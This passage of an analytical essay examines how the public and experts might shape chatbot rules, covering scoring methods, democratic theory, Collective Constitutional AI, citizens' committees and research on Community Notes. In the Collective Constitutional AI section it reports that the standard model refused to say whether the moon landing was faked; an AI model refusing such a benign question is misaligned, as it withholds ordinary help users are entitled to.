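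The scoring formula averages experts' ratings of a rule, weighting each rating by how much the public cares about that objective. Suppose a rule requires blunt instructions in an emergency. Experts rate its alignment as +0.8 with the aim of prompt action and −0.4 with the value of compassion. If these are the only two objectives and the public cares about them equally, the rule's weight is 0.2, so answers score higher for following it. If the public cared twice as much about compassion as about prompt action, the weight would be (0.8 − 2 × 0.4) / 3 = 0, and the rule would no longer affect the score.

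Participants ranked the objectives, but the formula counts them all equally. Konya and colleagues justify this by noting that every objective had almost total support. But people who support two objectives can still disagree about which to sacrifice when they conflict. Using the rankings as weights would be an improvement, although someone would still have to choose how to combine conflicting rankings. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier work on the theory behind the method, takes no firm position on how to combine many people's wishes into one decision.

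*Chain of Alignment* looked for shared aims and leaves conflicting ones to future work. The 2023 paper suggests a fallback, such as a simple approval vote, for issues that need a decision but lack consensus. Supporters can add that even thin aims constrain experts somewhat, because experts have to justify each rule by pointing to something the public endorsed.

### Did the public set the aims?

The experts edited the objectives before the public voted on them. Konya and colleagues included the second dialogue partly to catch any change of meaning that the experts or GPT-4 had introduced. Participants could vote against a bad objective, but they could not use the vote to restore one that had been removed. If they had asked that a chatbot never pressure them to involve their family, and the experts had removed this as clinically unwise, the remaining list could still have won 97 per cent support.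 Putting the original and edited versions on the same ballot would address the problem and take little extra work.

The participants were also more positive about AI than the wider public. Among them, 29 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI and 19 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 10 and 52 per cent in a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center. This difference probably does not explain the high support, which was at least 92 per cent in every group, including when participants were grouped by their attitudes to AI. It could have had more effect at the start, when participants proposed the statements, because people who distrust chatbots might have asked for different things, such as a quick handover to a human.

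### Can ends and means be separated?

The proposal assumes that once people agree on the ends, choosing the means is a technical matter, but that choice can also involve values. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, observed 19 online OpenAI workshops from January to April 2024, in which nine mental health experts sorted sample questions and drafted rules for the company's models. One expert proposed that the chatbot ask users what they could afford to pay for therapy, so that it could refer them to a suitable service. Experts can test whether asking this leads to better referrals, but whether a chatbot should ask a distressed person about money is partly a matter of privacy and dignity.

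Konya and colleagues partly anticipate this by letting the public vote on values as well as outcomes. These values constrain how a chatbot pursues its aims, so the public also has some say over means. But a value as general as compassion could support either side of the argument about therapy costs.

Some people object to a rule whatever its effects. According to OpenAI, a small group in every Collective Dialogues session felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, so better forecasts would not change their minds. If the public voted only on outcomes, these participants could not register their objection, and even a list of values would help them only if their value won enough support to be included.

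Experts also bring their own values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to use the same instructions and rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They differed most over suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to three coherent outlooks, one prioritizing safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context.

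These psychiatrists were rating answers for safety and quality, and such outlooks can affect those ratings. *Chain of Alignment* asks experts a narrower question, whether a rule would advance a stated aim, and they might agree more on that. But if they were split, the alignment number would not show it. An alignment of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the experts expect a rule to help and the rest expect no effect, or that 60 per cent expect it to help and 40 per cent expect it to do harm.

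Expert forecasts can also be poor. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Training and experience therefore don't guarantee good forecasts in the cases where the method relies on them most. Clinicians may still write good rules, since choosing a helpful reply is a different task from predicting who is at risk.

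Another difficulty is that people often learn what they want by seeing what is possible. *Editorial Alignment* (2026), a study of how editors' professional expertise can shape AI systems, describes setting objectives for a language model as "closer to design than to specification". Every technique for shaping a model limits which aims a developer can express through it. On this view, aims and methods have to develop together, so a single handoff from the public to experts comes too early to settle either.

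Besides separating ends from means, the work can be divided by task or by kind of case. Steingrüber and Baum split setting a model's rules into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons for and against an action, judging how strong each reason is, and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could name the reasons, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. Or experts could decide some kinds of case and the public others. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgment and public input may suit at least some uses of AI, but they leave open who should do which tasks.

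The case for separating aims from rules is therefore strongest when people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, as Alice and Ben do, and much weaker when they disagree about the rule itself, as with refusals to answer. A developer could find out which kind of dispute it faces by asking people who reject a rule whether they would accept it if it worked as the experts predict.

### From a score to a trained model

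The *Chain of Alignment* team proposed using its score to produce training data, block low-scoring answers, and test models before release, but did not train a model on it. Besides the small number of answers, the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may not judge compliance with a rule as an expert would, and that the formula treats each rule's effect as independent of the others. For example, an answer might satisfy two rules by acknowledging the user's distress at length and explaining a relaxation technique in detail, but make the helpline number hard to find as a result.

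Training models on this score would carry a risk like "helpfulness hacking" in Community Notes. The correlation of 0.841 was measured on answers that had not been optimised for the score, so it might not hold after training.

Later work suggests that training is practical in the same field. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a mental health model trained by reinforcement learning and reports three experts' ratings of 267 of its answers. The analysis of how far the experts agreed was about whether each answer was adequate, which is a different standard from whether it served aims the public had voted for.

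Other follow-up work has improved the way experts write rules. The experts in OpenAI's workshops had no model that followed their draft rules, so they could not see what the rules did. One warned that a rule that looks good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, make the same criticism of public consultations in which people contribute at the start and see the effect only after a company has trained and released the model.

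PolicyPad, the tool that Feng and colleagues built in response, lets a group edit a policy together and immediately see how a model behaves under it. In a trial with 22 mental health and legal experts, groups using the tool wrote policies with more ideas found in neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution than groups using a simpler version. For instance, they gave more specific guidance on when a chatbot should defer to a human professional. New ideas are not necessarily better, and the tool shows the model's responses but not how they affect the people who read them.

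The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a continuous process that the organization started in 2025. Public dialogues identify shared norms, a platform called Weval turns those norms into tests for AI models, and the results lead to new public input. Unlike a single vote, this cycle lets people revise their aims after seeing how models behave.

Konya and colleagues also suggest that AI could eventually replace the experts while the public still sets the aims. In their tests, GPT-4 predicted whether a rule would serve an objective about as well as a single expert, but less well than several experts combined. Today's models are far more capable. But the test measured agreement with human experts, so it could not have shown that a model was better than them. To learn that, a company would have to track what happened to users after they received the advice.

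## The case that consultation is not democracy

Whether a crowd, a panel or a mixture of both advises on a chatbot's rules, the company still decides what to do with the advice. Sceptics think this matters more than who gives it. Their argument runs:

- A decision is democratic only if the people it affects have equal and effective influence over it, including over which questions come up.
- Volunteer raters select themselves and companies appoint experts, so most of the people affected have no say.
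- The company frames the questions and may ignore the answers.
- Neither mechanism is therefore democratic, however good the advice.

The standard in the opening premise comes from mainstream democratic theory. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) imagines someone drafting rules for an association whose members all count as equally qualified to decide its policies. He arrives at five criteria, listed in the table below. One of them, control of the agenda, prevents a small group from limiting what the members can vote on. Dahl describes a committee of large property holders that lets everyone debate freely and vote equally, but only on matters the committee has already put forward, so nothing that threatens its interests ever reaches a vote.

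| Dahl's criterion | Community Notes | Company-appointed panel | OpenAI's 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance to make one's views known | Eligible account holders only | Members only | Calls for a broadly representative group |
| Equal votes | One rating each per note, weighted by the formula | No vote for outsiders | Leaves the voting method open |
| Equal chance to learn about the options | Links to sources, no discussion | Good for members | Calls for deliberation |
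| Final control of the agenda | Contributors choose posts, X sets the rules | Company | Not mentioned |
| Inclusion of nearly all adults | No | No | A representative group can stand in for everyone |

### Equal influence

Influence over Community Notes is very uneven in practice. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters gave roughly 80 per cent of the ratings, and activity has been about this concentrated since 2022. The busiest raters were also more politically polarised than the rest, and they repeatedly rated notes on the same people's posts. Running X's published code without a small share of these raters substantially changed which notes reached the public. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues,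 2025) found that writing is concentrated too, with the top 10 per cent of writers having produced 58 per cent of 1.8 million notes.

These figures are less damaging than they look, because Dahl asks for an equal opportunity to vote. Someone who ignores an election still had that opportunity, as does a contributor who rates two notes a year. Sceptics have better grounds to object to who may rate and how X counts the ratings. People without an X account have no say, and X has dropped raters whose early ratings did not match the formula's first results.

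Bridging also departs from one person, one vote. Each camp counts equally in the simplified formula, so if one camp has four times as many raters as the other, each rater in the smaller camp has four times as much influence. Supporters can fairly reply that established democracies do something similar when they give small states as many seats in an upper house as large ones. But those countries adopted their rules through a political process, whereas X's staff chose the bridging formula.

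An expert panel is less equal than community notes. The company picks the members, and a patient who disagrees with the physicians' rule about diagnosis can't vote on the rule or on which physicians sit on the panel.

### Who sets the questions, and who can ignore the answers

Like Dahl's committee, OpenAI's 2023 grant programme had a restricted agenda. Grant teams could write their own questions or choose from OpenAI's list, but the questions had to be about how models behave. Participants could discuss how a chatbot should answer medical questions, but not whether OpenAI should sell a medical product or release a more powerful model. OpenAI's definition of a democratic process leaves out control of the agenda, so a consultation could fully meet that definition and still fail Dahl's test.

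In early 2024 a journalist for VentureBeat asked whether OpenAI's Collective Alignment team was more than a public relations stunt. Tyna Eloundou, a researcher on the team, conceded that many would call its goal a "moonshot". She added that in a democracy people decide how many representatives to have, how voting works and whether to revise the rules. In OpenAI's consultations, the company and its grantees made those choices.

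Community Notes gives contributors more power than sceptics assume. They can write a note on any post they think needs one, and once a note passes, X's software displays it without a manager's approval. X therefore does not treat the result as mere advice, although it controls the formula and the thresholds, and contributors have no vote on those. Sceptics are right that chatbot companies treat the result as advice, since these companies keep the final decision.

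### Rating without discussion

People who rate notes do not have to discuss them. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues call the outcome "computational consensus", reached without direct deliberation or explicit representation. This troubles people who see reasoned discussion as central to democracy. In their view, a vote on whether a chatbot may name a likely diagnosis is worth more if voters have first heard from someone who got to hospital in time because of such an answer, and from someone who was frightened by one for no reason.

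Contributors seem to want to debate each other. They had marked about 68 per cent of the posts that had notes as not needing them, and some wrote a note to say so, usually to counter another contributor's. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues interpret this as people turning a moderation tool into a place for debate. But competing notes are a poor substitute for discussion, because contributors have only a sentence or two in each note to persuade the raters.

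Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry explains, gives silent rating limited support. It concerns votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly, and votes are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Discussion can weaken that independence, but Community Notes raters are already far from independent because they read many of the same posts and share political loyalties. The theorem also requires a correct answer, so it might apply to whether a video is old, but it has no clear application to how much risk a chatbot's users should be free to take.

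Panels can deliberate, as the lawyers in the University of Washington workshops did. But the discussion informs only the experts who take part, not the people who will live with the rules.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The case for expert panels relies on experts knowing things that other people do not. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, even in politics, but denies that this gives them a right to decide. He calls the inference from knowing better to having that right the "expert/boss fallacy".

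Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require others to do something by commanding it. In his medical example, a doctor's expertise gives a patient good reason to accept treatment, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from something else. It cannot come from expertise, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If knowing the truth entitled people to rule, and one religion were true, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone who doubted it, however sensible the doubts.

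Estlund therefore requires a justification for political power that every "qualified" point of view could accept. The belief that one's own race has a right to rule others is not qualified, so someone who holds it cannot defeat a justification by rejecting it.

Fairness alone is not enough either. A coin toss gives no one more influence than anyone else, but people would not accept being governed by one. Estlund concludes that a procedure must be generally acceptable and have some tendency to reach good decisions. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at identifying the guilty. He thinks democracy can have authority on the same grounds, even if some group of experts would decide better.

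The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but added that "What makes you boss?" is a real question, which some bosses can answer. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test is nearly circular. The charge has some force, since the test's result depends heavily on who decides which objections are reasonable.

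Bridging does not show that Community Notes meets Estlund's test, which is whether people could accept the procedure that decides. Bridging measures whether raters on both sides approve of each note, and they could like a note while reasonably objecting to X's control of the formula.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to a chatbot company. Estlund is writing about states, which can tax and imprison people. A rule against definite diagnoses does not require users to do anything, and a dissatisfied user can try another chatbot. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a company has the strongest moral reasons to hand over a decision when it affects third parties, the people affected cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. The diagnosis rule meets these conditions only weakly. A decision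 about when a powerful model is safe enough to release meets them much better, because an accident could harm people who have never used the model.

### Three replies

Supporters of consultation can accept Estlund's argument and still want the advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Dewey thought that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems are and to correct their biases. A company that asks dizzy users what confused them may write a better rule without claiming that their answers gave it the right to impose one. This reply works, but it means the company can say only that it consulted people, not that the public decided.

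Another reply is that legitimacy comes in degrees. Dahl says no state has ever fully met his criteria and none is likely to. He uses them as standards for measuring actual governments, so failing one does not make a process equivalent to rule by decree. The sceptics' yes-or-no conclusion hides the differences between a company that asks nobody, one that asks and must explain its refusals, and one that has bound itself to follow the result.

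The most practical reply is that companies will keep deciding alone while everyone waits for something better. Ovadya and colleagues regard government action as crucial but insufficient, because AI companies know more about their systems and can act faster than legislators, some governments are not fully democratic, and AI crosses borders. Several of these researchers work for organisations that design or run public consultations, so they have an interest in companies holding more of them.

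Sceptics fear that a consultation could make a company look accountable and so weaken the demand for laws. OpenAI anticipated this concern in 2023, when it said its efforts were meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. Dahl's criteria and Estlund's argument don't cover political behaviour, so they can't show whether legislators see those efforts the same way.

### The Democracy Levels

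Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each level describes how much power a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company, has handed to a democratic process. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
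| L1 | Informs the decision | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The participants' rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds the company | The company must apply the rules if they are feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as the planned release of a new model, triggers a binding process |
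| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Ovadya and colleagues put it at L4 for individual posts and L1 for its advice on general policy.

By the same reasoning, Community Notes contributors have roughly L4 power over individual notes, because their ratings automatically trigger a decision that X carries out. They have at most L1 influence over the system's design, and X could rewrite or close the system at any time, which could end even their L4 power. None of this power carries over to a chatbot. If a company asked the same crowd to rate proposed rules and then chose among the results, the crowd would be at L1.

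An advisory council of physicians also has L1 power. The same members would have L2 power if the company had to adopt their wording unless it used a veto procedure fixed in advance, and L3 power if the company could not refuse.

But a powerful council is not necessarily democratic. The levels measure only the transfer of power, so Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately. They ask whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, whether the process can withstand manipulation and whether outsiders can understand it. They also ask whether the company can bind itself and whether the public accepts the process. A physicians' council would be well informed but unrepresentative, and giving it a binding vote would move power from a company to a profession. Ovadya and colleagues warn against raising the level before the process is good enough,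 since the company could end up bound by a poor decision.

### Letting the public draft the rules

Sceptics who want more than consultation have several options. One is to have a representative sample of the public write the rules. Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on a constitution drawn from public votes. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes.

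The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements. The participants fell into two opinion groups, and the team ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

A statement's score is the estimated chance that a member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for the other group. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The team set that cut-off by working down the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's standard constitution.

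Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the standard model in all nine social categories tested, and did about as well in language understanding (72.3 per cent against 72.4) and mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

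The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions less well than the standard model, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a model that followed their rules would not necessarily reflect their views.

Sceptics can still object to how much the researchers decided. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, merged similar proposals and chose the cut-off. They also removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do this. That was reasonable for training, but it meant that participants could not vote to ask for such a feature. The researchers left the model to balance conflicting principles, and Anthropic did not have to use the result. Ovadya and colleagues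 count the experiment as a move from L0 to L1, and report that one clause was later used to train a released model.

### Choosing citizens by lot

A body with real authority whose members were drawn at random from the population would avoid both self-selection and appointment. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a version for publicly backed national AI models, with Denmark as their example. Any citizen could propose a provision or challenge an existing one, and a joint committee of developers and citizens chosen by lot would decide. The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. The minority's wording of a contested provision would stay beside the main text so that a later committee could adopt it.

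The committee is essential to the plan. Beltoft and colleagues classify open suggestions from citizens as "tokenism" on Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 scale of citizen power, because nobody has to act on the suggestions.

The researchers tested the process in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Bad-faith citizens usually proposed harmful provisions, and those on the committee voted for harmful provisions 95 per cent of the time. Honest members judged proposals correctly 85 per cent of the time. A proposal needed votes from at least half the committee. The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless, and required success in at least 95 per cent of runs. The process met this standard with up to 55 per cent of citizens acting in bad faith, or up to 80 per cent when the bad-faith citizens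 only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

Much of this resilience comes from the developers. If half the citizens act in bad faith, an average of 12 or 13 of the committee's 50 members will too. A harmful proposal then gets about 12 votes from them and five or six mistaken votes from honest members, well short of the 25 it needs. If citizens held every seat, about 25 members would act in bad faith, and the same proposal would pass with 27 or 28 votes.

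The simulation assumes that every developer is honest, which sceptics doubt. When at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, the typical share of harmless provisions was 100 per cent if developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58 per cent if they held half, and zero if they held a quarter. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that a large developer majority protects the constitution but reduces citizens' power. The simulation also labels every proposal as harmful or harmless from the start, whereas real committees would often disagree about what counts as harm.

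The committee fell behind even when everyone was honest. It could handle 20 items a round, and after 100 rounds an average of 465 were still waiting. Only 77 per cent of harmless proposals had made it into the constitution.

### Legislation

Laws bind companies whether or not they agree, and AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), by Taiwan's former digital minister, describes how public deliberation there led to new ones. In 2024 fraudsters were advertising fake investments with AI-generated videos of well-known people, including Nvidia's chief executive. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what should be done. It then brought together 447 people, who matched the population by age, education, region and occupation, to deliberate in groups of ten. Within months parliament unanimously supported new laws, and by 2025, according to the article, the scam advertisements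 were gone. The former minister helped to lead the effort and gives no figures for the decline.

The article recommends Community Notes as a model for AI, but its main example is closer to what sceptics want. Citizens recruited through random invitations discussed how to deal with fraud, and elected representatives turned the result into law. Fraud was also an easier problem than most questions about chatbots, since hardly anyone defends it. A parliament would struggle to legislate on how a chatbot should answer someone who feels dizzy, and the law could be out of date within a year. It could instead require companies to put certain kinds of rules to a citizens' body and accept the outcome.

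## How reliable crowd and expert judgments are

A parliament should know how often a citizens' body gets things right before making a company accept its rules, and a company should know the same about physicians before giving them a binding vote. Estlund asks the same of any procedure that claims authority. Crowds are easier to assess than panels because X publishes the notes and ratings, and researchers can compare a note with the facts. Much of the evidence on experts is about how much they agree with one another.

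### Are the notes accurate?

The best-known test of accuracy appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. Allen and colleagues randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. Their reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97 per cent accurate, 2 per cent partly accurate and 0.5 per cent inaccurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

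With a sample of this size, the true share of accurate notes is probably between 94 and 99 per cent. That is impressive for volunteers, but vaccines were a favourable subject. Scientists had already published a great deal about them, and 93 per cent of the notes cited sources of high or moderate credibility, such as peer-reviewed studies and news reports. Vaccine notes were only 1.4 per cent of the year's total, and volunteers may be less accurate on breaking news, such as a battle that has just begun.

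It is also unclear how much the bridging formula improves accuracy, since people who take the trouble to write a note with sources may be accurate anyway. Bertani and colleagues asked ten evaluators to judge the helpfulness of 160 notes, half from before X dropped its 84 per cent rule and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). The better evidence for bridging over a simple vote is still Wojcik and colleagues' survey, though it measured readers' reactions to notes and not whether the notes were true.

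### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Allen and colleagues asked lay people to judge news headlines, including contentious political ones. Politically balanced groups of only twelve people were about as accurate as professional fact-checkers.

Averaging explains how a small group can do so well. Suppose each person's rating differs from the truth by an error that everyone shares, b, plus a personal error with a typical size of σ. If k people rate independently, the average rating has an expected squared error of

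b² + σ² / k.

If personal errors are typically 2 points on a seven-point scale and there is no shared error, the average of twelve ratings is typically off by about 0.6 points. Political balance reduces the shared error because left-wing and right-wing errors partly cancel out. But adding more people doesn't correct a mistake that they all make. If none of the users have heard of a particular warning sign, they will all overlook its absence from an answer about dizziness, whether there are 12 of them or 1,200.

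This may be why lay judgment compares better with some kinds of expertise than with others. Andreou and Sirivianos cite earlier work in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to science experts'. Wack and colleagues describe a comparison in which crowds matched experts' accuracy in some settings but drew on inconsistent sources.

In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) had 432 participants write notes on political posts, first alone and then in pairs. A panel of experts and 1,610 lay Democrats and Republicans then rated the same notes from 0 to 10. Experts gave the joint notes an average of 3.4 and the individual ones 2.9. Lay raters also preferred the joint notes, but by a smaller margin, and the difference was statistically significant only among Republicans. Since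 everyone wrote alone first, some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

Experts and lay raters agreed more closely about what made teamwork succeed. Some pairs knew each other's political affiliation and others did not:

| Who rated the notes | Average gain, affiliation hidden | Average gain, affiliation disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Democrats | 0.45 | −0.05 |
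| Republicans | 0.54 | −0.04 |

All three groups of raters saw a clear gain only when the partners did not know each other's politics. A company comparing two ways of running a consultation might therefore learn much the same from lay raters as from experts. The experiment gives less reason to rely on lay raters for exact scores.

### Do notes slow the spread of false posts?

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared the spread of X posts that received a note with their estimated spread without one. After X attached a note, posts got 46.1 per cent fewer reposts than estimated.

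Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found a larger effect in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024). They collected repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts that contributors had written notes on between October 2022 and June 2024. They matched each post on which X showed a note with a similar post whose notes X had not shown, then compared the change in reposts. The notes reduced later reposts by 62.0 per cent on average, and the reduction grew from 38.6 per cent in the first hour to 68.2 per cent in the twelfth. Reposts of the matched posts had followed similar trends before the notes appeared, which supports the comparison, although a news report debunking a claim at about the same time could account for some of the fall.

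But in an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, an overlapping team (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that launching public notes, first in the United States and then worldwide, had reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets. They examined tweets from July 2021 to April 2023 and suggested that notes arrived too late.

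The findings are compatible because they measure different things. The large percentages describe what happens after a note appears, while the roll-out study looked at total engagement. As an approximation,

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note.

Dividing each study's total reduction by its reduction after the note gives the share of reposts still to come:

| Study | Reduction after the note | Total reduction | Implied share still to come |
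|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Chuai and colleagues, 2024 | 62.0% | 15.3% | 25% |

The figures in the last column are rough, because the effect varies between posts and one study followed posts for only 36 hours. Still, both studies suggest that about three-quarters of reposts came before the note appeared. In the 2024 data, posts with shown notes got half of their 36-hour reposts within about six hours, but the median shown note took 18.1 hours to appear. The researchers estimate that if X had shown every note two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1 per cent.

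The roll-out study also covered a period when notes had less influence, as its data ended six months after the American launch. In the later study, notes reduced subsequent reposts by about 25 per cent in each of the first two months, compared with 70.5 per cent after 21 months. If a quarter of reposts were still to come when a note appeared in those early months, the total reduction would have been about 6 per cent, which is hard to detect amid normal variation in engagement.

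AI writers may have shortened the delay since then. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer's notes received 55 per cent of all views of shown notes in June 2026, and they attribute this partly to the writer's speed. But people still have to rate those notes before they are shown.

Notes also make people more likely to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues' 2024 study compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below X's display threshold, and found that displaying a note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. Researchers at the University of Rochester compared posts that had public notes with posts whose notes only contributors could see, and put the effect at 32 per cent. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no sign that corrected users went on to post fewer misleading claims.

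A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, who may act on it within minutes. A correction 18 hours later would be little help to someone deciding whether to go to hospital, so the crowd's judgment has to shape the model before it answers.

### What X leaves without a note

Most proposed notes never reach the public. Social Media Today cites a Bloomberg analysis that put the share shown at under 10 per cent. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 43,782 of 437,396 notes (10.0 per cent) were shown, using data up to mid-2024. Of those shown, 30.2 per cent later lost their helpful status and disappeared, so about 7 per cent of all the notes were shown and stayed up.

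These percentages understate coverage, because several people may write notes on the same post and only one needs to be shown. Wack and colleagues cite a figure that 13.55 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note eventually had a note shown. Some of the hidden notes are also wrong or unnecessary, and the system is meant to hide those.

But accurate notes go unseen too. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined notes about misinformation on the US presidential election and found that 74 per cent of those it judged accurate never appeared. The group deliberately chose a divisive subject, so the figure is weak evidence about notes on less divisive subjects, such as cryptocurrency scams.

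The share of notes that X shows varies widely by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 22.2 per cent of notes about cryptocurrency, 7.4 per cent of those about elections and 6.3 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. Raters may reject political notes more often because more of those notes are poor, but people who disagree about a war can also disagree about an accurate correction.

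How hard a claim is to check also matters. Wack and colleagues studied about 2,250 posts about vaccines over eighteen months and asked 382 survey participants how plausible the claims were and how hard they would be to check. X was significantly less likely to show a note on claims that people thought were hard to check. The researchers suspect that volunteers skip notes that take effort to evaluate, since nobody has to rate any particular note. If so, crowds are weakest on plausible falsehoods, which are the most likely to deceive people.

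Professional fact-checkers have a similar weakness. Chuai and colleagues note in a 2024 study that limited staff have to concentrate on overtly false claims and leave more intricate ones aside. A company that trained a chatbot on either group's judgments would have many examples of obvious errors and fewer of subtle ones, but for questions about dizziness it would need more examples of subtle errors than of obvious ones.

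A shortage of ratings makes these gaps wider. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that the number of submitted notes rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3 per cent (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice.

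Notes in small language communities have particular trouble reaching helpful status. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, examined 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. In 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, no note had helpful status. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 7.8 per cent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9 per cent overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent, which suggests that the formula treats Greek notes fairly but too few people rate them.

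Readers can easily misread the absence of a note, because a post without one may be true, unchecked or the subject of a deadlock. X cannot use a note to confirm that a doubted post is true, because notes that call a post "not misleading" cannot receive helpful status (*Fact-check?*, 2026). Andreou and Sirivianos cite earlier research in which warnings on some false headlines made unmarked headlines seem more accurate.

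### How much the crowd relies on professionals

Volunteers don't usually establish the facts themselves. Borenstein and colleagues (2025), cited by Stewart and colleagues, estimate that at least 5 per cent of English-language notes link to a professional fact-checker, rising to 7 per cent among notes that X shows. In their own study of notes in all languages, Stewart and colleagues found that 3.2 per cent linked to one of 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network.

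X had shown 12.7 per cent of the notes that linked to professional fact-checkers, compared with 8.1 per cent of other notes, and raters had rejected 1.2 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others. The links may not be the cause, because professionals tend to check claims that have a clear answer, and notes on those claims might succeed anyway. The pattern also didn't hold in Italian. Italian notes cited certified fact-checkers more often than notes in the other larger languages, in 11.2 per cent of cases, but the ones that did were slightly less likely to appear than Italian notes in general.

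Community Notes contributors rely on professionals more than the low share of links to fact-checkers suggests. In the *JAMA* sample, nearly half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, so the volunteers were summarising scientists' work. The accuracy of notes on medical facts therefore depends partly on what experts have already established.

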